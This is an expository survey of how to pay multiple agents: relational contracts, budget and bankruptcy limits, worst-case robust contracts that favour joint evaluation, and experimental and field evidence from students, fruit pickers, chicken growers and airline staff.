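*Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2014) finds that a principal can be worse off when she can measure each agent's output, even though she could ignore the individual measurements and pay for the total. In the model, agents have some power to bargain over what they have produced if the principal breaks her promise. Agents with separate outputs would then still work fairly hard for their own share, whereas members of a team would free ride because they would have to divide the proceeds. A breakdown therefore does more harm when agents work as a team, which makes everyone's promises more credible. The argument requires that the firm could not cheaply start measuring individuals after a breakdown.

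When the principal can see individual outputs, the best scheme in these models is a tournament with a hurdle, in which the best performer wins the prize only if his output is high enough. When she sees only total output, she pays every agent a bonus if it passes a threshold.

*Relational Contracts, Multiple Agents, and Correlated Outputs* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2019) shows that correlation affects both schemes when outputs are normally distributed. For a team of two, a correlation of −0.5 halves the variance of total output compared with independent outputs. An agent's effort then has more influence on whether the team passes its threshold, so the same bonus provides 41% more incentive. This matters even though the agents don't mind risk, because the principal cannot credibly promise a larger bonus instead.

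In the tournament, the hurdle depends on the colleague's output. If the colleague produces 10% less than expected and the correlation is 0.5, the agent can win even if his own output is up to 5% below expectations, because conditions were probably poor. If the correlation is −0.5, conditions probably favoured the agent, and he has to exceed expectations by 5%.

When agents' outputs are independent, adding agents improves a tournament but weakens a team scheme. In a tournament, the principal has more relationships to lose, so she can credibly offer a larger single prize. In a team, she has to pay every member, and each has less influence on total output. *Relational incentive contracts for teams of multitasking agents* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2023) extends the tournament to agents who have several tasks and each receive an overall score.

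### When the principal has to work too

Some principals affect the results through their own hidden effort. The owner of a shopping mall wants shopkeepers to sell more, but sales also depend on whether she keeps the mall clean and maintains the car park. If she has to pay large bonuses whenever the shops do well, she has less reason to look after the property.

Srabana Gupta and Richard Romano studied this problem in 1998, and Fleckinger and colleagues adapt their argument to two independent projects. Suppose an agent who works succeeds with probability 0.6 if the principal works too, and 0.5 if she shirks. A success is again worth 10, so her effort adds 0.2 successes across the two projects, worth 2, before any change in bonuses.

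| Scheme | Total expected pay if she works | Total expected pay if she shirks | What she gains by working, before her own effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 4.00 | 2.78 | 0.78 |
| Individual | 4.00 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Relative | 4.00 | 4.17 | 2.17 |

All three schemes cost the same if everyone works, but they give the principal different incentives to work. If her effort costs 1, she shirks under joint evaluation. If it costs 1.5, she works only under relative evaluation.

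The principal's effort makes joint success more likely, so working harder increases the joint bonuses she expects to pay, which weakens her incentive to work. She pays relative bonuses only when the results differ, and here her effort makes that slightly less likely. If the projects succeeded less often, her effort could make differing results more likely and raise the relative bonuses she pays, but by less than it would raise individual bonuses.

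Kvaløy and Olsen cite a similar 1983 result by Lorne Carmichael, with the qualification that individual evaluation is better if agents dislike risk strongly enough.

### A fixed budget

A principal who intends to keep her promises may still be unable to afford them. If she can never spend more than 5 in a period, she can't afford individual evaluation in the running example, because two successes would cost 6.67. Paying only for joint success could cost 11.11, and paying only for succeeding alone could cost 8.33. She can afford the linked scheme, which costs at most 4.76 and has the same expected cost as individual evaluation.

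*Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) studies a principal who loses any part of her budget she doesn't spend, such as a grant reserved for rewards. Agents work on independent tasks and choose their probability of success, at a cost that rises increasingly steeply. If the budget is too small to make even one agent certain to succeed, every optimal contract divides all of it among those who succeed. Fixed individual bonuses are never optimal, because they leave money unspent when some agents fail.

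Suppose the budget is 6 and an agent who succeeds with probability p bears a cost of 6p². If the principal promises each of two agents a fixed bonus of 3 for success, each chooses a success probability of 0.25. If she instead pays the whole 6 to an agent who succeeds alone and splits it when both succeed, each chooses 0.4. If she pays each agent 3 only when both succeed, neither makes any effort.

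When agents differ, the principal can assign them different weights and divide the budget among the successful ones in proportion to those weights. Goel and Hann-Caruthers call this a Luce contract and prove that some Luce contract is always optimal, though it may also have to rank some agents ahead of others. They recommend Luce contracts even to principals without a fixed budget, because these contracts minimize both the maximum and the variability of total pay for any efforts they can induce. In the running example, the linked scheme reduces the variance of total pay from 5.33 to 3.05.

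### A firm that may run out of money

These results favour linking agents' pay, but Marinakis, in *Tournaments and Piece Rates under Limited Liability, Liquidity Constraints and Peer Effects*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a firm that may go bankrupt. In this analysis, which is part of a line of work with Theofanis Tsoulouhas, Marinakis compares an ordinary piece rate with a tournament that pays each agent a base amount, plus a bonus for exceeding the group's average output or minus a penalty for falling short. The bonuses and penalties cancel out, so the firm's total wage bill does not depend on the agents' output.

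In Marinakis's numerical example, 30 agents dislike risk and share a common shock, which would normally favour the tournament. The firm expects to earn 14.53 per agent from a tournament and 14.17 from a piece rate. But under the tournament it has to pay each agent a base of 4.53 even if the shock wipes out all production. Agents will not rely on that promise if the firm lacks the assets to keep it.

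If the firm's assets are worth less than 4.53 per agent, it has to reduce the base and weaken the incentives. The tournament remains more profitable until assets fall to about 2.33 per agent. Below that, the piece rate is better because its wage bill falls with output.

This advantage depends on agents being able to absorb losses. In the same example, the best piece rate would require each agent to pay the firm 11.11 if he produced nothing. When Marinakis instead guarantees the agents a minimum payment and gives the firm ample funds, tournaments are again better when there are common shocks.

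Uncertain prices can also favour the tournament. If the price of output might fall below the piece rate, a firm paying piece rates could lose money on every unit its agents produce. The tournament's fixed wage bill protects the firm from that.

Some evidence from American farming fits the theory. Tsoulouhas and Vukina found in 1999 that tournaments were most common among chicken processors, which were the largest firms, less common among turkey processors and least common among the smaller pork companies. These industries also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

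The budget result and the bankruptcy result fit together because the money runs short at different times. A fixed budget is hardest to keep to when many agents succeed, so the principal wants a bill that doesn't grow with success. A firm that pays wages out of sales is poorest when agents fail, so it wants a bill that shrinks with failure. The running example shows both limits:

| | Both fail | One succeeds | Both succeed |
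|---|---|---|---|
| **Money available** | | | |
| Fixed budget | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No reserves, each success brings in 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total bill** | | | |
| Individual evaluation | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Linked scheme | 0 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Prize that someone always wins | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Individual evaluation exceeds a fixed budget when both agents succeed. A firm without reserves can afford individual evaluation, but it cannot pay a guaranteed prize when both agents fail. The linked scheme is affordable under either constraint, as long as the agents can tell whether anyone succeeded. If only the principal can judge the work, she has to give up the purse even when both fail, so she needs the money before the work begins.

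## What if the principal does not know every action open to the agents?

Earlier sections calculated each bonus from two known actions, working and shirking. Real agents have more choices. A sales manager may know what happens when her staff follow the company's script without knowing every easier way of selling they might discover.

In the running example, suppose that a success is worth 10 to the principal and that she does not know what her agents could do besides work. Under the individual bonus of 3.33, an agent who works nets 1. If he finds a costless shortcut that succeeds with probability 0.31, he expects 1.03 from it and stops working. The principal's expected profit from him falls from 4 to 0.31 × 6.67 = 2.07. The worst such shortcut for her succeeds just often enough to tempt him, because he would ignore one that succeeded less often.

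Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proposed a way to choose a contract in this position. The principal puts no probabilities on the unknown actions. For each contract, she finds the lowest expected profit she could earn over every possible set of actions that includes the ones she knows, and she picks the contract for which this figure is highest. Economists call this the *worst-case* or max-min standard. (The robust prizes in the section on tournaments apply it to unknown luck.)

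Under an individual bonus b, the worst shortcut succeeds with a probability just above 0.6 − 1/b, so the guaranteed profit per agent is (0.6 − 1/b) × (10 − b). This is highest at b = 4.08, where it is 2.10, compared with 2.00 at the bonus of 3.33.

Carroll proved that with a single agent, no contract guarantees the principal more than paying him a fixed share of output. Suppose the agent receives a third of what he produces and could earn 400, after his own costs, from an action the principal knows. He will take an unknown action only if it also earns him at least 400 after costs, so his pay must average at least 400. The principal receives twice his pay, so she gets at least 800 on average. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that such linear contracts are optimal by this standard under a broad range of assumptions.

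### A new reason to link pay

*Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) shows that, under the worst-case standard, the principal has a reason to link two agents' pay even when their luck and work are unconnected. The informativeness principle gives her no reason to do so in this case.

In Kambhampati's example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, and work costs the agent 0.25 and always succeeds. The best individual bonus is 0.50, so an agent who works nets 0.25. He would prefer a costless shortcut if it succeeded more than half the time. If it succeeds just over half the time, both agents take it, and the principal's profit per agent falls from 0.50 to about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

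Now suppose the principal pays the 0.50 bonus only if both agents succeed. A working colleague always succeeds, so an agent whose colleague works has the same incentives as before, including to take the same shortcuts. But if both take the shortcut, a successful agent collects the bonus only half the time. His success then costs the principal 0.25 on average instead of 0.50, and her profit per agent is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

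The result depends on joint evaluation keeping the reward for working the same when the colleague works, while reducing pay when both agents shirk. Each agent then loses money because the other shirks, and the principal keeps that money.

Relative evaluation instead raises a successful agent's average pay when his colleague takes a shortcut. Suppose the principal pays an agent 0.60 for succeeding alone and 0.40 when both succeed. If both agents take a shortcut that succeeds half the time, a successful agent receives 0.50 on average, compared with 0.40 if his colleague worked. The principal's profit is again 0.25.

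| Shortcut's chance of success | Individual (0.50 for any success) | Relative (0.60 alone, 0.40 together) | Joint (0.50 together only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (both agents work) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Just over 0.5 (both take the shortcut) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 (both take the shortcut) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.455 |

This relative contract earns more than individual evaluation in the first and last rows, but under the worst-case standard only the lowest figure matters. Kambhampati proves that no relative contract with the same terms for both agents has a better guarantee than the best individual contract. For any such relative contract, there is a shortcut that both agents would take, leaving the principal with what she would earn from an individual bonus equal to the average pay for a success. The best individual bonus does at least as well.

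### When shirking spreads

Under joint evaluation, two shortcuts can be worse than one. A working paper version, Kambhampati (2024), *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, adds a second. The first has an effort cost of 0.125 and succeeds just over three-quarters of the time. An agent whose colleague works takes it because it saves him 0.125 in effort and lowers his expected pay by slightly less. Once both agents have switched, a success earns each of them only 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 on average. Each is then also tempted by a shortcut that requires no effort and succeeds with probability 5/12, which neither would have taken while the other worked.

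If the agents have many shortcuts, each slightly easier than the last, each agent can respond to the other's shortcut with an easier one until they almost never succeed. The contract that pays 0.50 only when both succeed then guarantees the principal nothing. Individual evaluation avoids this form of free riding.

Joint evaluation still comes out ahead if she designs it with this danger in mind:

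| Pay for joint success | Pay for succeeding alone | Guaranteed profit per agent, one unknown action | Guaranteed profit per agent, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the principal moves slightly towards joint evaluation. The lowest possible chance of success falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, while the average pay for a success falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Her guarantee is therefore 0.47 × 0.55 = 0.26. The best contract, in the last row, raises the joint bonus to 0.67, which makes each round of undercutting less attractive.

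The working paper finds that the best contract includes some pay for succeeding alone when work produces a smaller surplus. In the running example with a success worth 10, the principal should pay about 7.60 for joint success and 0.50 for succeeding alone, by the paper's formula. This guarantees her 2.40 per agent, compared with 2.10 under individual evaluation.

### What the proof requires

Kambhampati's result that the best contract must use joint evaluation rests on these assumptions:

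- There are two agents, and each either succeeds or fails.
- Their luck is independent, and neither can affect the other's result.
- Any action open to one agent is open to the other, including those the principal does not know about.
- Everyone is risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.
- Both agents have the same contract, and it depends only on their results.
- If there are several equilibria, the agents play the one the principal likes best.
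- Every action she knows costs the agents something, and at least one produces more than it costs.

Under these conditions, every contract with the highest guarantee pays more for joint success than for succeeding alone, and nothing for failure.

The third assumption connects the agents again because a shortcut available to one is available to both, although their luck is still independent. This connection differs from a common shock to sales, which would favour relative evaluation. The working paper also notes that unequal contracts can sometimes do better when the agents have the same actions.

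The choice of equilibrium matters a great deal for some contracts. Suppose the principal pays 0.50 only for joint success, and the one shortcut succeeds a tenth of the time. The agents then face another stag hunt, and if both take the shortcut, her profit is only about 0.10 per agent.

The principal is also not allowed to ask the agents which actions they can take. If she were, she could pay them nothing whenever their answers differed, which would make honest answers an equilibrium. She could then set the usual contract for the actions they reported. Kambhampati rules this out because the aim is to find one contract that works in many circumstances without adjustment.

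### More agents and more outcomes

The published paper drops most of these assumptions but reaches a weaker conclusion. It allows any number of agents, many levels of output and different actions for each agent. It also no longer assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, only that each chooses a *rationalizable* action, meaning a best response to something the others might sensibly do.

Some joint contract then guarantees the principal at least as much as the best individual contracts do, however badly the agents coordinate, and strictly more if they play the equilibrium the principal prefers. Under this joint contract, each agent receives a share of his own output, and that share rises with the average output of the others.

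In the two-agent example, paying 0.60 for joint success and 0.40 for succeeding alone has this property. If the agents coordinate as badly as possible, the principal still gets at least 0.25 per agent, the same guarantee as under individual evaluation. If they have the same actions and play her preferred equilibrium, she gets at least 0.27. Kambhampati's revised manuscript, *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent Agents*, points out that the two schemes tie only if the agents coordinate against their own interest.

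This general theorem shows that joint evaluation can beat individual evaluation, but not that it beats every other contract. Nobody has yet worked out the best contract for more than two levels of output.

That gap matters for the paper's main application. Daniel Rees, Jeffrey Zax and Joshua Herries studied 3,795 salespeople at one company in 2003. The salespeople worked alone, yet 3,287 of them had joint contracts, which put a weight of 0.7 on a measure of their own sales and 0.3 on a measure of the group's. Kambhampati suggests that such a contract could protect a manager whose staff discover easier ways of working. The theory supports the contract's general form but not its exact formula, and peer pressure could also explain why the company linked the salespeople's pay.

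### When agents might also affect each other

Kambhampati's principal knows that neither agent can change the other's result. Dai and Toikka (2022) drop this assumption in *Robust Incentives for Teams*. Their principal knows some of the agents' actions and what these produce together, but any unknown action might help or harm a colleague.

A tournament can then fail completely. In an example from Dai and Toikka's 2017 working paper, each agent has a costless action, such as taking credit for his colleague's output, that makes him the winner if the colleague does anything the principal knows about. Taking credit is the better choice for each agent, so both do it, neither produces anything, and the principal still pays the whole prize, which leaves her worse off than if she had offered none.

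Dai and Toikka prove that this danger extends beyond tournaments. If a contract could lead two agents to disagree about which of two outcomes is better, it guarantees the principal no more than paying nothing would. Individual evaluation has this problem too, because each salesperson prefers a week in which only he makes a sale to one in which only his colleague does. Each might therefore use some action unknown to the principal to gain at the other's expense.

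The best contract gives each agent a fixed share of the total value the team produces, so the agents and the principal all agree about which outcomes are better.

The same contract would waste money in Kambhampati's setting, because an agent who cannot affect his colleague's sales will not work harder for a share of them. The principal should instead pay the agent more for his own success when his colleague also succeeds.

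Free riding also makes the linear contract's guarantee small. Dai and Toikka show that if agents i have effort costs c_i, the principal can guarantee herself a profit only if the value of their known output exceeds

(√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)².

The principal can guarantee herself a payoff from n identical agents only if their output is worth more than n times the total cost of their effort. In Kambhampati's example, two agents whose effort costs 0.25 each must produce more than 1 in total. They produce 2, so a guarantee is possible. The best linear contract gives each agent about 35% of total output and guarantees the principal 0.17 from the pair. If she knew that the agents could not affect each other, joint evaluation would guarantee her 0.67.

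The principal can gain a lot by ruling out some of the actions that agents might have available. For example, a manager can reasonably assume that salespeople don't affect each other if they have separate territories and no shared customers, but not if they work as a team on the same accounts.

Both analyses leave out contracts chosen at random. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends Dai and Toikka's model to a principal who chooses the agents' shares at random.

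### Is the worst case too cautious?

Guarding against every possible shortcut is expensive if there are none. Suppose the agents in Kambhampati's example can only work or do nothing. A bonus of 0.25 is then enough to make them work, and the principal earns 0.75 per agent. Under the contract with the best guarantee, which pays 0.67 for joint success, she earns 0.33. A manager with good reason to think shortcuts are rare would give up more than half her profit to insure against them.

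Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, considers the objection that real decision-makers rarely plan for the worst case. Carroll replies that they rarely have a probability for every possibility either. Real decisions fall between these two extremes and are hard to model, so models of either extreme can be useful. A researcher can also use the worst-case standard to study a contract's strengths without claiming that any manager thinks this way.

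This defends the standard better as a research tool than as advice to a manager who has reasonable beliefs. The more useful finding for her is that joint evaluation can also be better when judged by average profit, the ordinary standard. The working paper gives a model in which a costless shortcut is available with some known probability. In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that both agents have a shortcut that succeeds 70% of the time, and that otherwise they can only work or do nothing.

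| Scheme | Profit per agent without the shortcut | Profit per agent with the shortcut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, 0.25 for any success | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Joint, 0.25 only if both succeed | 0.75 | 0.578 | 0.66 |

Preventing agents from taking this shortcut would require an individual bonus of 0.83, which is too expensive. The principal does better to let them take it when it exists and pay them less when they do. The gain from joint evaluation is small here, and it arises even if the principal is not pessimistic, but only if the agents tend to have the shortcut at the same time. If the shortcut were very likely, she would do best to pay nothing and let them use it.

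A principal who mostly trusts her model can also start from the best contract for that model and adjust it to guard against small errors. Carroll describes research on this approach. In one version, by Kristóf Madarász and Andrea Prat, a seller gives buyers back a small part of her profit, so that a slight mistake about what they want costs her little. Carroll and Delong Meng found a similar adjustment for hidden effort.

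Researchers also disagree about how reliable worst-case guarantees are. Brooks and Du argue that planning for the most difficult environments tends to produce simple rules that also work elsewhere. Ball and Kattwinkel's *Robust Robustness* (2024) finds that many published guarantees fail if the true probabilities lie just outside the range the designer considered. This criticism concerns uncertain probabilities, not unknown actions, but Kambhampati's principal faces a similar risk if her agents can affect each other after all. Her best contract in the running example pays an agent 0.50 for succeeding alone, so the agents can prefer different outcomes. By Dai and Toikka's theorem, that contract would guarantee her nothing if the agents could affect each other.

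## What happened when the schemes were tried on people?

Researchers have tried tournaments, piece rates and team bonuses on students, fruit pickers, chicken farmers and airline staff. The most useful studies for a principal choosing a scheme compare two kinds of performance pay, because almost any reward for results can look good compared with no reward.

In Victor Lavy's 2009 study, Israeli teachers competed for cash prizes based on how far their students' exam results exceeded expectations. Results improved, and Lavy traced the gain to extra lessons after school and changes in teaching methods. The comparison group received no bonus, so the study shows that a tournament can raise results more than a flat salary does. It did not test whether a tournament works better than paying each teacher for their own students' results.

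### The same average effort, but a wider spread

In Lazear and Rosen's theory, a tournament and a piece rate can produce the same effort when there is no common shock. *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) tested this on students. Each student chose a number from 0 to 100 to represent effort and paid more for higher numbers. The experimenters then added a random number to get the student's output. In the basic version, the predicted effort was 37.

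Average effort came close to the prediction under both schemes, but individual students' effort varied much more in the tournaments. In some tournaments, students chose extremely low effort levels, which they did not do under piece rates. One likely reason is that a student in a tournament has to guess what his rival will do to work out his own best effort, while a student on a piece rate does not.

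Uneven effort is wasteful when each extra unit costs more than the last. Suppose an effort of e costs e²/10,000 dollars. Two students who both choose 37 spend 27 cents in total. If one chooses 57 and the other 17, their average effort is the same, but they spend 35 cents.

### When contestants share more luck

The usual argument for tournaments is that they remove the effect of common shocks, meaning luck that all contestants share. This experiment had no common shocks, but Wu and Roe (2003) included them in *Performance and Welfare Effects of Tournament Contracts*. They ran four sessions with 12 students each. Shared luck played a larger role in some sessions than in others, but the total variance of luck stayed the same. In the tournament, the student in each pair with the higher output won the larger of two payments. Under a fixed standard, which is a form of individual evaluation, a student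 earned the larger payment for any output above 41.

Wu and Roe set the payments so that a risk-neutral student would choose an effort of 37 and net 47 cents per round in every case. These are the averages after the students had practised:

| Shared part of luck | Effort: tournament / standard | Student's net pay: tournament / standard | Principal's profit: tournament / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
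| None | 39.7 / 36.4 | $0.41 / $0.49 | $2.58 / $2.59 |
| 10% | 40.1 / 43.3 | $0.41 / $0.50 | $2.30 / $3.25 |
| 50% | 36.6 / 40.6 | $0.46 / $0.47 | $2.72 / $2.98 |
| 70% | 32.1 / 39.9 | $0.49 / $0.45 | $2.18 / $2.62 |

As shared luck grew, effort fell in the tournament but not under the fixed standard. Wu and Roe suggest that risk-averse students work partly to protect themselves against bad luck. When most of the luck is shared, the tournament removes more of the risk, so they have less reason to work.

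The smaller prize gap in the 70% session could also explain the result. Near ties are more common when individual luck matters less, so Wu and Roe reduced the gap from 55 cents in the 10% session to 32 cents in the 70% session. In theory the two changes cancel out, but students who noticed the smaller gap more than the closer contest would have worked less even if they didn't mind risk.

Students did better in the tournament than under the standard only when shared luck was at its largest, because they worked less. The two prizes always totaled about $1.21, so students received about 61 cents on average however hard they worked. At 70%, effort cost them an average of 12 cents, compared with nearly 20 cents at 10%.

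Wu and Roe calculated the principal's profit from the students' output, at 10 cents per unit of the pair's average. She earned less from the tournament in every row. On a second measure, under which she loses money if output falls below 37 but gains nothing if it is higher, she earned slightly more from the tournament in the last two rows.

These results don't refute the case for tournaments under common shocks, which is mainly that agents who bear less risk will accept lower average pay. Wu and Roe kept average pay the same in every session, so the principal couldn't save money this way.

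### Giving each scheme its best terms

Agranov and Tergiman (2011), in *Incentives and Compensation Schemes*, fixed the agents' costs, their dislike of risk and the size of the shocks, then calculated the version of each scheme that was most profitable for the principal. They tested a tournament, an ordinary piece rate and a *relative piece rate*, which pays an agent for each unit he produces and deducts a smaller amount for each unit his colleague produces. In one version of the relative piece rate, an agent received 13.63 tokens, plus 0.65 for each unit of his own output, minus 0.36 for each unit of his colleague's.

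Each of the 184 students worked under one scheme. To make them behave like risk-averse agents, Agranov and Tergiman converted their tokens into chances of winning cash, with each extra token adding less to the chance than the one before. Economists disagree about how well this method works.

A tournament should earn more than a piece rate here if the variance of shared luck is more than twice that of individual luck. The ratio was 1.3 in one setting and 3.7 in the other.

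| | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared luck 1.3 times individual luck** | | | | |
| Relative piece rate | 35.8 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Piece rate | 30.8 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| Tournament | 26.9 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| **Shared luck 3.7 times individual luck** | | | | |
| Relative piece rate | 45.1 | 39.4 | 33.4 | 23.8 |
| Piece rate | 35.2 | 34.9 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
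| Tournament | 40.6 | 25.4 | 28.6 | −1.7 |

In the first setting, the three schemes ranked as predicted. In the second, the tournament failed where theory most favours it over a piece rate. When shared luck became more important, most students raised their effort, but typically by only about 4 units, and a few chose zero effort.

The principal then lost money because her wage bill did not fall with output. The two prizes came to 52.6, while two students who each chose 25.4 produced only 50.9 on average. Under the relative piece rate, lower effort also reduced the wage bill. That scheme and the ordinary piece rate earned about the same in this setting, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

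Agranov and Tergiman also asked whether people would avoid a scheme that penalises them for a colleague's success. They let 47 other students choose among the three schemes, which were designed to be equally attractive. Before trying them, 26 chose the relative piece rate, 12 the piece rate and 9 the tournament. After 20 rounds of each, 28 chose the relative piece rate, 9 the piece rate and 10 the tournament.

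### A prize that grows with output

A principal can also protect herself from low effort in a tournament by linking the prize to the agents' output. Güth, Levínský and colleagues (2010), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates Revisited*, tested this with 112 participants, mostly students. In each of 16 groups, one participant acted as the principal and chose how to pay the other six, who competed in pairs. There was no common shock. The principal could combine a fixed prize, a piece rate and a prize that grew with the pair's total output.

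All 15 available contracts had a predicted effort of 20 per agent. Luck would add an average of 20 units to each agent's output, so a pair would produce 80 units, worth 1,600 to the principal. A piece rate alone would cost the principal all 1,600, a fixed prize would cost 800, and a prize of 8 for each unit the pair produced would cost 640.

Each principal chose a contract three times. In 16 of the 48 choices, they picked the pure output-linked prize, which earned them 910 on average, against a predicted 960. Only one choice was a pure fixed prize, which earned 656 against a predicted 800, and nobody chose the pure piece rate. Agents worked less under the contracts that were better for the principal, but not by enough to change the ranking.

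The experiment shows that a prize can be cheaper than a piece rate, but it doesn't show that competition is needed to get the saving. The piece rate was expensive because it also paid agents for output that came from luck. Suppose the principal had instead offered each agent an individual bonus of 800 for producing more than 50 units. An agent who chose an effort of 20 would win it a quarter of the time, and a slightly lower threshold would make that effort worthwhile. The two bonuses together would cost about 400 on average, less than any contract on the list.

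### Fruit pickers who held back

*Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004) examines seasonal pickers on a British fruit farm. Unlike laboratory subjects, who are usually strangers, the pickers lived together and worked side by side. The farm first paid them by relative performance. A picker's hourly pay was a fixed wage multiplied by his productivity and divided by the average productivity in the field that day. Someone who picked 6 kilograms an hour when the average was 5 earned 1.2 times the wage. If all the pickers doubled their output, their pay would not change.

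Managers chose this scheme because weather and field conditions affected everyone's output, which is the standard reason for relative evaluation. Halfway through the 2002 season, they switched to piece rates because they thought productivity was too low. Average productivity rose 59%, from 5.01 to 7.98 kilograms an hour. After allowing for differences between workers, fields and stages of the season, Bandiera and colleagues estimated the increase at 50% or more.

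The farm switched every field on the same day, so something else could have caused the increase. But the pickers had no warning, and the workforce barely changed around that date. The increase also appears when only the ten days before the switch are compared with the ten days after. Pickers who arrived later showed no similar jump when they reached the level of experience the others had at the switch, so experience does not explain it. The pickers also did not sort the fruit less carefully after the switch.

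A purely selfish picker would have worked almost as hard under relative pay. By working harder he raised the average and so reduced his own pay slightly, but with about 40 people in a field this effect was tiny. He also reduced everyone else's pay, which matters only if he takes their interests into account. Let π be the weight he gives to each colleague's benefit from pay compared with his own. For N identical pickers, the model implies that

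effort under relative pay ÷ effort under piece rates = √((1 − 1/N)(1 − π)).

With N = 40 and π = 0, the ratio is 0.99, so the switch should have raised productivity by about 1%. With π = 1, pickers would do as little as possible under relative pay, because extra effort brings the group nothing. The observed rise of 59% implies a π of about 0.6. Bandiera and colleagues estimate an average π of 0.65 after allowing for differences in ability.

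Another test uses friendships among the pickers. Each picker named up to five friends on the farm, and the groups in each field changed from day to day. Under relative pay, a picker with all five friends in his field was about 21% less productive than he was with none. Under piece rates, working with friends had no effect on productivity, so distraction from chatting alone does not explain the drop.

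Pickers might have held back because they cared about their colleagues or because they feared retaliation. The published version, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), separates these motives using a second kind of fruit the pickers also harvested, which grows on tall, dense shrubs that hide workers from one another. Relative pay did not reduce productivity on this fruit. Pickers who held back purely out of kindness would have done so even when unseen, so the restraint looks more like the collusion that agents can sustain when they meet repeatedly and observe each other's effort.

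The study is a strong warning against relative pay in close groups, but it provides less evidence about common shocks. A supervisor still set each day's piece rate according to how much she expected people to pick in that field. Her forecasts were generally accurate, so the pickers were largely protected from bad conditions.

### Pickers who knew who would win

Competition can also fail when agents don't try to cooperate. *Individual incentives and workers' contracts* (Choudhary, Gabriel and Rickman, 2020) tested two schemes on 72 citrus pickers in Pakistan who normally earned a flat 150 rupees a day. For two weeks, the three best pickers in each of two groups won daily prizes of 150, 100 and 75 rupees on top of this wage. For the next two weeks, every picker instead received 0.25 rupees for each kilogram beyond 600. The best pickers could roughly double their pay under either scheme.

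Both schemes raised productivity by about 30% on average compared with the flat wage. But pickers were 8% less productive under the prizes than under the piece rate, or about 25% less after Choudhary and colleagues adjusted for weather, field conditions and other changes over time.

The whole difference came from a group whose members had worked together since at least the start of the season. In that group, the prizes reduced productivity by about half at the tenth percentile and by a third at the twenty-fifth, but the most productive quarter showed no clear change. The other workers, who were locals hired for this harvest, performed about equally well under both schemes.

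Choudhary and colleagues think that workers in the established group knew each other's abilities and soon realised who would keep winning. The further a worker in that group fell behind the day's winner, the less he picked the next day. The newly formed group showed no such pattern. This result fits the theory of unequal contestants better than the disputed evidence from golf does.

A tournament with more prizes might have done better. Only three prizes were available for roughly 36 people, so more than nine in ten pickers won nothing on a typical day. More prizes would have given weaker pickers something to compete for. Both groups also worked under the tournament before the piece rate, so the pickers' added experience may have raised their output under the piece rate in ways the adjustments did not fully capture.

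### Chicken farmers and shared conditions

American poultry companies have used relative pay for decades. They supply chicks and feed to independent farmers, who raise the birds in their own sheds and face similar weather. Tsoulouhas (2013), in *Do Tournaments Solve the Adverse Selection Problem?*, describes the usual contract as a base payment adjusted by how far a farmer's performance is above or below the group average. Marinakis analysed the same form of contract.

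In 1994, Charles Knoeber and Walter Thurman published a study of growers who had worked under both this formula and prizes awarded by rank. They tested three predictions of tournament theory, and the data were consistent with all three. First, raising every prize by the same amount will not change performance. Second, weaker growers will take more risks, since an ordinary result is unlikely to win them a prize. Third, companies will handicap stronger growers or avoid mixing growers of different abilities.

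Knoeber and Thurman estimated in 1995 that such contracts transferred nearly all of the growers' risk to the companies. Most of this was price risk, which a contract can remove without comparing growers, so the estimate is weak evidence of the value of relative evaluation itself.

Comparison also adds a risk, since a grower's pay depends on who else is in his group. Yet companies usually offer every grower the same pay formula. Tsoulouhas suggests they do this because, once comparison removes shared luck, the results already reveal much of the difference in ability, so the company gains little by offering separate contracts to stronger and weaker growers. In his model, a single contract is best unless growers' abilities differ widely.

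Many growers dislike the system, and some politicians have proposed banning it. Wu and Roe report that Armando Levy and Tomislav Vukina simulated a ban using North Carolina data and concluded that it would reduce total welfare. In their own simulation, Roe and Wu found little evidence that a ban would increase total welfare, though it might help less able growers. Both results depend on assumptions about how growers would behave under contracts they had not experienced.

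### When everyone shares a bonus

In 1995, Continental Airlines promised its hourly staff $65 each for every month in which the airline ranked among the top five in the United States for punctuality. Free riding should be severe in a company with tens of thousands of employees. If one baggage handler's effort raised the chance of a bonus by a tenth of a percentage point, it would have raised his expected bonus by 6.5 cents.

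Marc Knez and Duncan Simester reported in 2001 that Continental's punctuality improved after it introduced the bonus. Continental was making many other changes at the time, so they compared airports where its own employees handled the flights with airports that used outside contractors, whose staff could not earn the bonus. Punctuality improved more where the staff were eligible.

Knez and Simester attribute this to employees watching each other. Staff work in small crews, and one person who fails to do his job can delay a whole flight. An employee may gain almost nothing from working harder, but colleagues who want the bonus can see if he slacks and put pressure on him. The study therefore supports joint pay where efforts are complements and colleagues can observe each other. The bonus also depended on beating other airlines, so it combined joint evaluation within the company with relative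 evaluation between companies.

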